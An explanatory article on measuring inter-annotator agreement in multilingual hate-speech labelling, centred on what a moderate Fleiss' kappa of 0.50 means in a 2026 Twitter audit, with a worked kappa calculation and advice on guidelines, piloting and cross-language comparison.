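# Inter-annotator agreement in multilingual hate-speech labelling and what moderate Fleiss' kappa values mean

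## Labelling posts as hateful, offensive or neutral

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different people, working separately, give the same label to the same item. Researchers who build hate-speech datasets report it because classifiers learn from the labels, and estimates of how much hate circulates on a platform come from counting them. They usually report agreement as a single number. When three or more people label each post, that number is often Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss published in 1971.

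In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) audited Twitter in the largest manual labelling effort in hate-speech research so far. Trained native and near-native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries where English dominates on the platform. Three annotators independently marked each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. Fleiss' kappa was 0.50, which the authors call moderate.

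The annotators agreed on far more than half the tweets, despite the kappa of 0.50. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already released 240,000 labelled tweets from the same day, languages and countries, and all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of them. Agreement can be this high with a moderate kappa because of what the annotators were deciding and how rarely the hard decision came up.

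### The three labels

The audit took its definitions from Twitter's Hateful Conduct Policy at the time. A tweet is hateful if it promotes or incites violence against a protected group, or attacks one directly. Protected groups are people who share a race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. An invented and fairly mild example is "Norwegians are filthy, don't rent to them." A tweet is offensive if it is abusive, profane or insulting but does not target a protected group, as in "Shut up, you useless clown." Everything else is neutral, such as "Missed the bus again, so I'm walking."

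To tell hateful posts from offensive ones, the annotator has to work out whom the post attacks and whether it attacks them as members of a group, not how rude it is. "My landlord is a filthy crook" is offensive whatever the landlord's nationality, but it becomes hateful if the writer adds "like all Norwegians". A calm sentence with no insult, such as "Norwegians should be kept out of public office", is also hateful, because the audit's definition covers calls to exclude a protected group from public life. Short posts often leave the target or the reason for the attack unclear. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues found many replies that might have been hateful but lacked the context needed to tell. Quotations can also be hard to label, since a post like "My uncle says Norwegians are filthy and I'm sick of hearing it" repeats an attack without making one.

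The line between hateful and offensive also depends on which groups the definition protects. HateDay counted political groups among the possible targets of hate, and one of its sample hateful tweets, from the German data, calls the Greens vermin. The 2026 definition does not list political groups, so the same tweet would now count as offensive. In HateDay, about 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, and political targets made up as much as 66% of that hate. In the audit, the German figure is 0.25%. The two samples are not identical, but the change of definition plausibly explains most of the fall.

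Confusing the two labels has practical consequences because Twitter's policy prohibited hateful posts but permitted merely offensive ones. Offensive posts are also far more common than hateful ones. In HateDay, the ratio was 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. At the Portuguese ratio, an annotator who mislabelled one in nineteen offensive tweets as hateful would produce as many false hateful labels as there are hateful tweets.

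### Where the scheme came from

The three-way split comes from Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. Earlier systems tended to treat any post with a slur or swear word as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues objected that people also use such words when quoting song lyrics, playing video games or talking among friends, and that a detector that doesn't distinguish these uses from hate speech mislabels many people as hate speakers.

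Crowdworkers sorted about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive language, or neither. The tweets all contained terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. The instructions warned that a particular word, however offensive, did not by itself make a tweet hateful. Although every tweet contained a Hatebase term, the majority label was hate speech for only 5% of them and offensive language for 76%.

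### Several annotators and one label

When only one annotator labels a post, nobody can tell a mistake from a hard case. Adding two more annotators shows where they disagree, but not why. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers, and traced annotation problems to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These problems need different fixes but can look the same in the data. For example, a two-to-one split may come from a tired annotator who misreads a tweet or from a careful one who cannot tell whom a reply is about.

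Most projects then reduce the votes to a majority label, the one that more than half of a post's annotators chose. With three annotators, a post has no majority only if all three choose different labels, which happened on 0.2% of the tweets in HateDay. Davidson and colleagues left tweets without a majority unlabelled, while the annotators in the audit discussed such tweets until they settled on a label.

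Majority voting is a good defence against independent mistakes. If three annotators answer a yes-or-no question and each independently gets one post in ten wrong, the majority will be wrong on fewer than three posts in a hundred. But a majority label hides how close the vote was, and close votes are more common in some categories than in others. In the 2017 data, coders agreed least on hate speech, the category the dataset was built to capture. A majority labelled 5% of all tweets as hate speech, but the vote was unanimous for only 1.3%, about a quarter of them. For offensive tweets, the figures were 76% and 53%, so about 70% of the majority labels were unanimous.

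HateDay has a similar imbalance. The annotators split two to one on 6.4% of tweets, while only about 0.7% were labelled hateful, so contested tweets outnumbered hateful ones by roughly nine to one. Many of those disputes must have been about whether a tweet was offensive or neutral, but a different vote or two could easily have changed the number of tweets labelled hateful.

### Why a high percentage can mean very little

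The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which annotators chose the same label. Davidson and colleagues reported a score of 92%, supplied by the crowdwork platform, but that number is hard to interpret. In their own breakdown, the coders were unanimous on only about two thirds of tweets. If each tweet had exactly three coders, about 77% of coder pairs would have agreed, so the platform must have been calculating something else.

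A high percentage of correct or matching labels can mislead when one label dominates. The audit found that only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, on average across languages. An annotator who never used the hateful label would be right about hatefulness 99.7% of the time but would miss every hateful tweet. Similarly, if two annotators read the same 1,000 tweets and each mark three as hateful, with no overlap, they disagree on six tweets and agree on 994. Their raw agreement is 99.4%, even though they didn't both mark any tweet as hateful.

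In their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) describe a case in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to another. If two annotators assign labels at random in those proportions, both will choose the common label on 90.25% of items (0.95 × 0.95) and the rare one on 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), so they will agree on 90.5% without reading the items. Two annotators who did read the items and agreed on 90% of them would be doing slightly worse than chance.

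Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance by measuring the agreement annotators reached beyond it as a share of the most they could have reached. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The audit's kappa of 0.50 means that its annotators reached half of the possible agreement beyond chance. When nearly all posts are neutral, chance agreement is already very high, so a fairly small number of disputed posts can lower kappa to 0.50. Annotators can therefore be unanimous on more than nine tweets in ten and still have only a moderate kappa.

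The audit's annotators also checked 300,000 of the tweets for scams and adult content. Raw agreement was above 97% for both, so the percentages alone would not have revealed the difference in kappa, which averaged 0.71 across languages for adult content and 0.25 for scams. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low kappa for scams to their being rare as well as harder to label consistently, so not all of the gap reflects confusion among the annotators. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, considers the raw percentage a useful baseline, particularly in exploratory work, but warns that it can overstate reliability when the categories are unbalanced.

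### Agreement is not correctness

Kappa measures how much annotators agree with one another, so it can be high even when their labels are wrong. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses to the same event, who may share a prejudice and both be mistaken about what happened.

Davidson and colleagues noticed that their coders treated racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but tended to see sexist language as only offensive. Under a definition that protects gender, as the audit's does, an attack on women for being women is hateful. Three annotators who shared the coders' habit would all mislabel it as offensive, and their agreement would raise kappa. A majority vote would not correct the error, because the case for majority voting assumes that people make mistakes independently.

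A bad rule can also produce high agreement. Annotators told to mark every post with a swear word as offensive and every other post as neutral would agree almost perfectly but identify no hate speech. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement, and that tight deadlines may do so too, because hurried annotators rely on superficial cues. Davidson and colleagues suspected that haste had affected some of their own data. For example, their coders marked one tweet as hate speech although it was protesting a sports team's racist name and contained a slur only because the name was one.

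Artstein and Poesio take inconsistent labels to mean that some annotators are wrong or that the scheme does not suit the data. James, however, allows that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity or legitimate differences of interpretation. Artstein and Poesio's stricter view fits the audit better, at least in principle, because the audit's annotators were applying a written policy, not giving their personal opinions. A tweet either breaks such a policy or does not, even if the policy is sometimes too vague for annotators to tell which. But a kappa of 0.50 does not show that half the labels, or any particular share of them, are wrong, because a two-to-one vote can still produce the right label.

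Checking whether labels are correct is a separate step from measuring agreement. Harvey and colleagues report that many teams skip it and treat the majority label as a "silver label", a stand-in for the gold labels that experts might provide. The audit's first author, however, reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful and corrected the label where necessary. This review could correct tweets wrongly labelled as hateful and restore the label to hateful tweets that two annotators had outvoted. It could not catch a hateful tweet that all three had missed, and it left one person to make the final decision on hate in every language. The kappa of 0.50 describes the annotators' separate labels, so the final hate labels may be better than it suggests, but kappa does not measure by how much.

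### Agreement between countries

Annotators in one country can agree with each other and still, as a group, disagree with annotators elsewhere. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) measured this by having annotators from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 posts as hate or non-hate, a simpler choice than hateful, offensive or neutral. They collected five votes per post in each country and used the majority vote as that country's label. All five countries' labels matched for only 56.2% of the posts.

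One disputed post was a joke about Harlem that readers would find hurtful only if they knew that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood of New York. Majorities in four countries labelled it hateful, but the South African majority did not. A high kappa among South African annotators would not have revealed this difference, and could even have made their label seem obvious.

*Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) compares individual annotators from the same five countries and shows that Singaporeans agreed less with one another than with Americans. A national majority label can therefore hide considerable disagreement among annotators from that country.

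In the 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues gave each language and each country its own sample of tweets and its own three annotators. Each kappa therefore measures how consistently three people labelled one sample, not how far countries agree with each other. For example, the Kenyan annotators were not asked to label the American tweets, so the audit does not show whether they would have given them the same labels as the American annotators did.

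## Setting up the labelling so that languages can be compared

Kappa depends on who labels the posts and how, as well as on how clear the posts are. To compare Spanish with Turkish, researchers therefore have to use the same procedure in both languages, or at least know where it differs. HateDay and the 2026 audit are a good running example because both use tweets from the same day but differ in their sampling, definition of hate and quality checks.

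### Sampling posts

For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues drew 20,000 random tweets for each language and country, excluding retweets. For the audit, they drew 30,000 random tweets per language and country and another 15,000 weighted by engagement. A tweet's chance of selection in the weighted sample was proportional to the likes, replies, retweets and quotes it had received about ten minutes after posting, so tweets with no engagement by then were excluded. The random sample is the one to use for estimating how common hate is, while the weighted sample is closer to what people see.

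The audit's kappa for each language covers the popular and random tweets together. Popular tweets may contain more or less abuse than random ones, and kappa tends to be lower when nearly all posts are neutral. If the annotators had labelled only the random tweets, kappa could have been different even with every label on those tweets unchanged.

Other ways of collecting posts affect agreement more strongly. For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) searched for German tweets about the refugee crisis using hashtags such as #RefugeesNotWelcome, then removed any that were hard to understand. Removing confusing posts should raise agreement, even though the remaining posts are no clearer than before. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) created short test sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, each designed to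 be either clearly hateful or clearly not. Three native speakers per language checked them, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.85. That is far above the audit's 0.50, but it doesn't mean that Thai is easier to label than Spanish.

A comparison between languages needs the same sampling rule in each, and preferably the same dates, since a riot or an election can change what people post. Even then, the mix of posts will differ. In HateDay, 1.7% of Indian tweets were hateful but only 0.2% of Kenyan ones. The country samples, unlike the language samples, rely on locations that the researchers inferred from users' profiles, which worked for only about a quarter of users.

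### Recruiting annotators

For the audit, Tonneau and colleagues looked for native or near-native speakers who had annotation experience and knew local usage. For languages with several dialects, they tried to find annotators from different places. They paid $5 to $24 an hour, depending on the annotator's country, education and experience.

HateDay drew its annotators from a wider range of countries for some languages than for others. The three Arabic annotators came from Egypt, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates, and the three English annotators were an American, a Nigerian and a German who was fluent in English. All three Turkish annotators were from Turkey, and all three Spanish-language annotators were from Mexico, although people in more than twenty countries tweet in Spanish.

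A team with mixed backgrounds will probably understand more of the tweets, but it may also disagree more. Someone from Cairo and someone from Tunis can differ over whether a word is an insult, and both can be right about how people use it at home. People with similar backgrounds may agree simply because they share habits and blind spots. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), a proposal for testing the reliability of labelled data, argues that a high value on any agreement measure can mean only that the annotators are alike, not that another group would choose the same labels.

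Sharing a nationality does not guarantee agreement, though. If the teams stayed much the same between the two releases, the audit's highest kappa (Turkish, 0.65) and its lowest (Spanish, 0.36) both came from teams whose members shared a country. Three Mexican annotators may have had trouble with slang from Spain or Argentina, but nobody tested that.

### Writing guidelines: one rule or many opinions

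Before writing guidelines, a project has to decide whether annotators should give their own judgements or apply somebody else's rule as best they can. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. Descriptive labelling suits a researcher studying what different people find hateful, while prescriptive labelling suits a platform that needs a classifier to enforce its policy. HateDay and the audit both use prescriptive labelling.

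Low agreement means different things under the two approaches. In a prescriptive project, it means that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and the team can fix this by reviewing the disputed posts, correcting mislabelled ones and rewriting unclear rules. In a descriptive project, it may reflect the differences of opinion that the researchers set out to record. Some of it may still come from careless reading, but error is hard to separate from opinion because there is no rule to check a label against. Röttger and colleagues conclude that kappa can at best measure how subjective a descriptive task is, not how well the annotators worked or how good the dataset is.

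To show how much the choice matters, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets from the dataset of Davidson and colleagues as hateful or non-hateful. They asked the first group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked the second group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and gave it detailed guidelines. They asked the third group the same question as the second but gave it only a short definition.

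| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

All three groups labelled the same tweets, so the differences must come from the instructions or from which annotators happened to be in each group. The gap between the detailed guidelines and the other two conditions is much too large to be explained by the chance assignment of annotators. The detailed guidelines also did not raise kappa by changing how often annotators used each label, since chance agreement, calculated back from the table, was about 0.7 in all three groups.

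The short definition did no better than no definition. Röttger and colleagues also found that the first and third groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disputed, which suggests that people with only a brief definition fall back on their own opinions. A project designed to be prescriptive can therefore still collect descriptive labels.

Ross and colleagues had found something similar in a smaller study. They asked 56 people about 20 of their German tweets. Of these participants, 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, while the other 31 saw no definition. Participants answered whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but also works with missing labels and ordered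 categories. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and people who had seen the definition did not consistently agree more.

The definition did change participants' answers. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% in the other group. Their answers to the hate-speech question and the ban question differed in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues infer that these participants had partly aligned their own opinions with the definition, yet they still disagreed about which tweets it covered. Even the researchers, who knew the existing definitions well, reached an alpha of only 0.38 when pairs of them labelled the collection. With 20 tweets and 56 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the definition, but its main conclusion, that annotators need more detailed instructions, fits the later experiment well.

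Even good guidelines leave some disagreement. No one can write a rule for every post, and more rules won't help annotators label a reply whose target is impossible to identify. So the audit's kappa of 0.50 is a reason to look for faults in the guidelines or the training, but some of the disagreement may be impossible to fix.

### Keeping the guidelines the same across languages

The experiment by Röttger and colleagues also shows what can go wrong in translation. Suppose the English team receives twenty pages of rules and examples, while the Indonesian team gets a one-page summary. They would then be in roughly the same position as the second and third groups, whose kappas were 0.78 and 0.15 on the same tweets. A reader who saw only the results might conclude that Indonesian hate speech is harder to recognise.

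Examples need particular care because a literal translation of an insult may be harmless or much more offensive than the original. Ng and colleagues began SEAHateCheck with English sentence templates. For Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, two translators per language edited machine translations or wrote their own. They started with one template for each of 22 types of test and reviewed these with local experts before continuing with the rest. The same routine would work for the examples in a rulebook.

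The local experts also consulted each country's laws and advised on which groups its test should treat as protected. People living with HIV are a protected category in the Philippine and Vietnamese material but not in the Thai. Using a separate list for each country is sensible for testing a classifier for use in one country, but it makes comparison harder because the label "hateful" covers different things in different places. A project can serve both purposes by applying one common list everywhere and recording attacks on locally protected groups in a separate field.

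The definition can also change within a project, as it did when the audit dropped the political groups that HateDay had included. Annotators then no longer have to distinguish harsh criticism of a party from hatred of its supporters, which should improve agreement. But hateful labels also become rarer, which can lower kappa. We can't know in advance which effect will be larger, and it may vary by language, since political hate was common in the German tweets and absent from the Arabic ones. HateDay's figure of 93.4% unanimous tweets is therefore only a rough guide to how often the audit's annotators were unanimous.

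Differences in definition, which can lower agreement even on clear posts, are a bigger problem for anyone who combines datasets made by different teams. *Explain the Flag* (2026) relabelled existing English, French and Greek datasets using its own definition of hate speech. Agreement with the original labels was generally low, especially in French. The English and French datasets seemed to use a narrower definition, while the Greek one marked more posts because its makers were looking for offensive speech.

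The design of the annotation screen also affects the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators judged tweets for both hate speech and offensive language. They marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Two language teams that saw the questions in different orders could easily differ by that much in how often they used the label, and their kappas could differ too.

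The audit's annotators also looked for scams and adult content, but only in the engagement-weighted tweets and a third of the random ones. Since this was the same for every language, it shouldn't bias a comparison between languages, but it could affect a comparison between the two kinds of sample.

### Piloting

In a pilot, a small batch of posts is labelled before the main labelling starts, so that the team can see where annotators misunderstand the guidelines. For HateDay, each annotator labelled 100 posts taken from existing hate-speech datasets. Tonneau and colleagues repeated the pilot until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7.

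Such training rightly raises kappa in the main task, because annotators who learn that an insult aimed at one politician is offensive but not hateful will label later insults of that kind the same way. But training can also produce agreement on unwritten rules. For example, one team might decide during a discussion that sarcasm is always neutral, while a team in another language decides the opposite. Both teams would then have a high kappa, but their hate rates would not be comparable. Writing every such decision into the shared guidelines and sending it to all the teams largely avoids this problem.

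The 0.7 threshold is less demanding than it looks. With 100 posts and three annotators, each two-to-one split lowers alpha by a little over 0.01 if chance agreement is about a half. Five fewer splits, perhaps from an easier batch, would therefore lift a team from 0.65 to just above 0.7. A team that retakes the test until it passes will eventually pass by luck. The pilot posts also came from datasets with far more hate than ordinary Twitter, so alpha in the pilot poorly predicts kappa on random tweets, and all twelve of the audit's kappas were below 0.7.

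Projects should publish how many rounds each team needed and the alpha from each round, including the failed ones. If the German annotators passed on the first attempt and the Portuguese on the fifth, the Portuguese team had more training, and a later comparison of the teams' kappas would understate how hard the Portuguese annotators found the task at first. A final batch that each team labels only once, even if the result is poor, would give a fairer estimate.

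### Assigning posts and checking the work

In both projects, the same three people labelled every tweet in their language or country sample. Researchers can therefore see whether one annotator tends to disagree with the other two, but one person's habits also affect the whole sample.

Suppose three annotators sort 1,000 posts into abusive and neutral. Two of them mark the same 100 posts as abusive, and the third marks those 100 plus another 100 that the others consider neutral. Kappa is 0.71. If someone who shared the first two annotators' standard replaced the third, kappa for the same posts would be 1.

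The alternative is to spread posts over a larger pool of annotators, so that different people label different posts. One unusual annotator then matters less, but each post's result depends more on who happened to receive it. Ross and colleagues did this on a small scale, dividing their tweets into six parts and giving each part to a different pair. The method of assignment and the workload should be the same in every language being compared. The audit gave each annotator 45,000 tweets. At 100 tweets an hour, the pace that Tonneau and colleagues assume for professional moderators elsewhere in the paper, that is 450 hours of reading, enough for people to get tired or for their standards to drift.

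The audit guarded against inattention mainly by dividing the work into chunks of 2,500 tweets and hiding four test items in each. Two were posts from existing hate-speech datasets, and two were examples of scams or adult content that the researchers generated with GPT-5.1. The first author checked the items beforehand. An annotator who missed any of the four had to keep relabelling the whole chunk until they found them all.

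Checking annotators on four clear cases is a good way to catch someone who marks everything as neutral, which is tempting when more than 99% of tweets are not hateful. Removing careless labels will usually raise kappa. But four items can't test an annotator very precisely, since someone who recognises 80% of clear cases would still pass all four about 41% of the time.

Annotators were also supposed to flag every test item, so one who called too many tweets hateful would never fail the test. After having to redo 2,500 tweets, a cautious annotator might reasonably start marking anything doubtful, and agreement would rise or fall depending on whether the other two did the same. Adding a few neutral or merely offensive posts that look hateful, such as a complaint about racism that quotes a slur, would correct for this. Ng and colleagues used both positive and negative controls when they validated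 machine-written sentences.

### Adjudicating disputed labels

Adjudication means settling disputed labels by discussion or by an expert's decision. The audit used both, and the first author reviewed the possible hate in every language. Having the same final judge helps in comparing the amount of hate found in each language, but not in comparing kappas, which are calculated from the annotators' original votes.

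Any project that adjudicates disagreements should keep the original votes and calculate agreement from them. If annotators discussed every disagreement until they settled it before kappa was calculated, the result would be 1 however confusing the posts had been. Less complete forms of this do happen. *NepEMO* (2025), which presents a dataset of Nepali Reddit posts labelled for emotion and sentiment, reports Fleiss' kappas between 0.87 and 0.94 and attributes them to several phases of annotation that helped to resolve conflicts. Those values may be very informative about the finished labels, but they can't be compared with a kappa from annotators who worked independently.

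A dataset's documentation should also describe the labelling procedure consistently. In the November 2024 version of the HateDay paper, Tonneau and colleagues wrote that all three annotators and an expert re-examined every tweet that had no majority or at least one hateful vote. The June 2025 version and the description published with the dataset mention only a majority vote. A single hateful vote could lead to a hateful label only under the first procedure, which matters to anyone training a classifier on the data. The individual votes would show which procedure was used, but Tonneau and colleagues describe columns in the released dataset for the final label and the target of the hate, not for the three votes.

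### What a comparison between languages needs

Teams that label different posts can't show whether they apply the rule in the same way, even if every step is identical. To show that, they have to label some of the same posts, which means translating them. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) is a rare example of this. Its English, Urdu and Spanish teams labelled 10,193 tweets between them, with kappas of 0.83, 0.80 and 0.82 within the teams. The researchers also had 510 tweets translated into English and labelled by all three teams. Kappa across the teams was 0.79, almost as high as within them.

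This is decent evidence that the teams shared a standard for a simple two-way choice. It is weaker evidence about the original Urdu and Spanish tweets, because a translator has to decide what an ambiguous insult means and may remove the ambiguity that annotators would have disputed. The researchers also say the translated tweets helped support agreement, so those tweets may have served partly as training. A stronger test would use posts from every language, including difficult ones, translate each post into all the other languages, and withhold them from the annotators until training was over. Bilingual readers could then mark the posts whose meaning or tone had changed in translation.

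Comparing languages also requires more than one team per language. The audit has 45,000 tweets for each language, so its kappas are precise for the three people who produced them. But labelling more tweets with the same team would not show what a different team would have done, and one person can move kappa by nearly 0.3, as the example with the stricter third annotator illustrates. With only one team per language, there is no way to tell whether the gap between Turkish and Spanish comes from the languages, the tweets or the six annotators.

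For *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021), annotators in Budapest, Kuala Lumpur and Mexico City labelled facial expressions in videos, using the same platform and the same list of 30 emotions. The paper's measure, also called cross-replication reliability, compares labels between two groups of annotators instead of within one. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* explains that in a perfect replication, agreement between the groups equals agreement within each. If two Spanish teams each had a kappa of 0.6 but agreement between them was much lower, each team would have its own consistent standard, and the labels would depend on which team a project hired.

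A second team would need to label only a sample of the tweets. In the audit, 36 people produced about 1.6 million labels. If three more people per language or country each relabelled 2,000 tweets, they would add 72,000 labels, or between 4% and 5%. A random 2,000 tweets would contain only about six hateful ones, so the researchers would have to include extra tweets that the first team had marked as hateful or offensive, and then calculate both teams' kappas on that same set. If both Spanish teams had kappas well below those of both Turkish teams, it would be much harder to attribute the difference to the particular people who did the labelling.

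## Calculating Fleiss' kappa from three annotators' labels

To calculate Fleiss' kappa, researchers need only a table with one row for each post and one column for each label. Each cell holds the number of annotators who chose that label for that post. The table doesn't show which annotator chose which label, so kappa would stay the same if two annotators swapped their labels on a post.

### The formula

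Suppose each of N posts has labels from n annotators, who choose among k possible labels. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of annotators who gave post i the label j. Fleiss's 1971 formula begins with the agreement on each post, Pᵢ, which is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The symbol Σⱼ means summing over all k labels. Three annotators form three pairs, so Pᵢ can only be 1 (a unanimous post), 1/3 (a two-to-one split) or 0 (three different labels). Observed agreement, P, is the average of Pᵢ over all N posts. With three annotators, it equals the share of unanimous posts plus a third of the share with a two-to-one split. In HateDay, where those shares were 93.4% and 6.4%, observed agreement is about 95.5%.

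Chance agreement depends on how often annotators used each label overall. Let pⱼ be the share of all Nn labels that are label j. Two labels drawn at random at these rates would both be j with probability pⱼ², so chance agreement is:

Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ²

Kappa combines the two:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The formula assumes that every post has the same number of labels. Dropping many incomplete posts can distort the result. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted half the ratings at random in three simulated datasets. When they calculated kappa from only the complete items, it was off by more than 20% on average in all three.

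### A worked example with ten posts

Three annotators label ten posts as follows.

| Post | Hateful | Offensive | Neutral | Agreement (Pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (each) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All posts | 4 | 8 | 18 | average 0.80 |

For post 6, the formula gives (0 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 1) / (3 × 2) = 1/3. Seven posts are unanimous and three have a two-to-one split, so the ten values add up to 8 and observed agreement is 0.80.

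Of the 30 labels, 4 are hateful, 8 offensive and 18 neutral, which gives shares of 0.133, 0.267 and 0.600. Chance agreement is 0.133² + 0.267² + 0.600² = 0.449. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.449) / (1 − 0.449) = 0.64.

If one annotator had marked post 10 as offensive, its votes would be 2-1-0 instead of 3-0-0. Observed agreement would fall to 0.733 because the annotators would no longer be unanimous on that post. Chance agreement would rise slightly, to 0.460, and kappa would fall to 0.51. Changing one of the 30 labels would therefore move kappa from "substantial" to "moderate" on the widely used scale by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch.

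In the audit's sample of 45,000 mostly neutral posts, changing one post from unanimous to split would typically lower kappa by less than 0.001. But agreement on a rarely used label can still depend on a few votes, and the overall kappa does not show this.

### Agreement on one label at a time

A category kappa measures agreement on one label against all the others. For the hateful label, offensive and neutral votes merge into a single "not hateful" category, and the rest of the calculation is the same. After this merge, only post 9 of the original ten has a split vote. Observed agreement is 0.933, chance agreement is 0.133² + 0.867² = 0.769, and the category kappa is 0.71.

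| Label | Share of labels (p) | Category kappa | p(1 − p) | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.133 | 0.71 | 0.116 | 21% |
| Offensive | 0.267 | 0.49 | 0.196 | 35% |
| Neutral | 0.600 | 0.72 | 0.240 | 44% |

The overall kappa is the average of the category kappas, weighted by p(1 − p). Here, that is (0.116 × 0.71 + 0.196 × 0.49 + 0.240 × 0.72) / 0.551, which is again 0.64. The weights add up to 1 − Pₑ, the denominator of kappa, which is 0.551 here.

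The category kappas show that these annotators had most trouble with the offensive label, which was involved in all three splits. When post 10 changed, the hateful kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.26 and the offensive kappa from 0.49 to 0.37, while the neutral kappa stayed at 0.72. The overall kappa fell only from 0.64 to 0.51, which obscures the much larger drop in agreement on the hateful label.

The manual for the statistics package Stata has a similar example for its *kappa* command, in which five raters sort ten subjects into three categories. The overall kappa is 0.42, but the kappas for the individual categories are 0.29, 0.67 and 0.35. For Cohen's kappa, a related measure for two annotators, Warrens (2014) argues that a separate figure for each category is more informative than one overall number when there are three or more categories.

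### How little a rare label counts

The weight p(1 − p) is largest when a label accounts for half of all votes and very small when the label is rare. Suppose 0.3% of votes are hateful, 5% offensive and 94.7% neutral. The hateful share is close to the audit's average, and the other two are illustrative.

| Label | Share of labels | p(1 − p) | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.3% | 0.0030 | 3% |
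| Offensive | 5% | 0.0475 | 47% |
| Neutral | 94.7% | 0.0502 | 50% |

A three-way kappa then measures almost entirely whether annotators can separate offensive posts from neutral ones. In a set of 10,000 posts with these label rates, 90 of the 30,000 labels are hateful. Those 90 labels could fall on 30 posts with three hateful votes each, which is perfect agreement about hate, or on 90 posts with one hateful vote each, which is no agreement. If the annotators also split between offensive and neutral on 755 other posts in both cases, the overall kappa is 0.50 with perfect agreement about hate and 0.44 with none.

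The hateful category kappa has gone from 1 to about 0, yet both overall values count as moderate. (The fall of 0.06 is twice what the 3% weight suggests because a disputed hateful vote is also a dispute about the label that the other two annotators chose.)

The audit's kappa of 0.50 is compatible with nearly any level of agreement on hate. Tonneau and colleagues report an overall kappa for each language and country but no category kappas. They mention that agreement was highest for more extreme hate speech, which is plausible but doesn't show how well annotators agreed on less extreme hate speech. A kappa for the hateful category would be more useful to anyone who wants to use the hateful labels.

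### Confidence intervals

A kappa calculated from a sample of posts is an estimate, and another sample would give a somewhat different value. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true kappa in 95% of samples. As James notes, the narrower the interval, the more precise the estimate.

Researchers usually calculate a confidence interval for Fleiss' kappa with the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the existing one. From N posts, they draw N at random with replacement, so some posts appear several times and others not at all. Each post keeps all its labels. They calculate kappa for the new set, including its chance agreement, and repeat the process at least 1,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the range of the middle 95% of the results.

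Keeping each item's ratings together and recalculating chance agreement both matter. Zapf and colleagues tried a bootstrap for Krippendorff's alpha that did neither, and with 100 items its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. The standard version came close to 95% across 81 simulated scenarios, though it did slightly worse with three raters than with five or ten. The scenarios did not include categories as rare as hate on Twitter, so the method is less well tested for such categories.

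Researchers also have to resample the same unit they originally sampled. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical responses, used 10,000 bootstrap samples. For its agreement figures, it resampled sections of responses, because the researchers had selected the posts for repeated labelling section by section. For its performance figures, it resampled whole responses, which gave slightly wider intervals than resampling sections. In the audit, the unit would be the tweet, and the random and engagement-weighted samples would need separate resampling. A project that collected whole conversations should resample conversations, since replies in one thread are often hard to label for the same reason.

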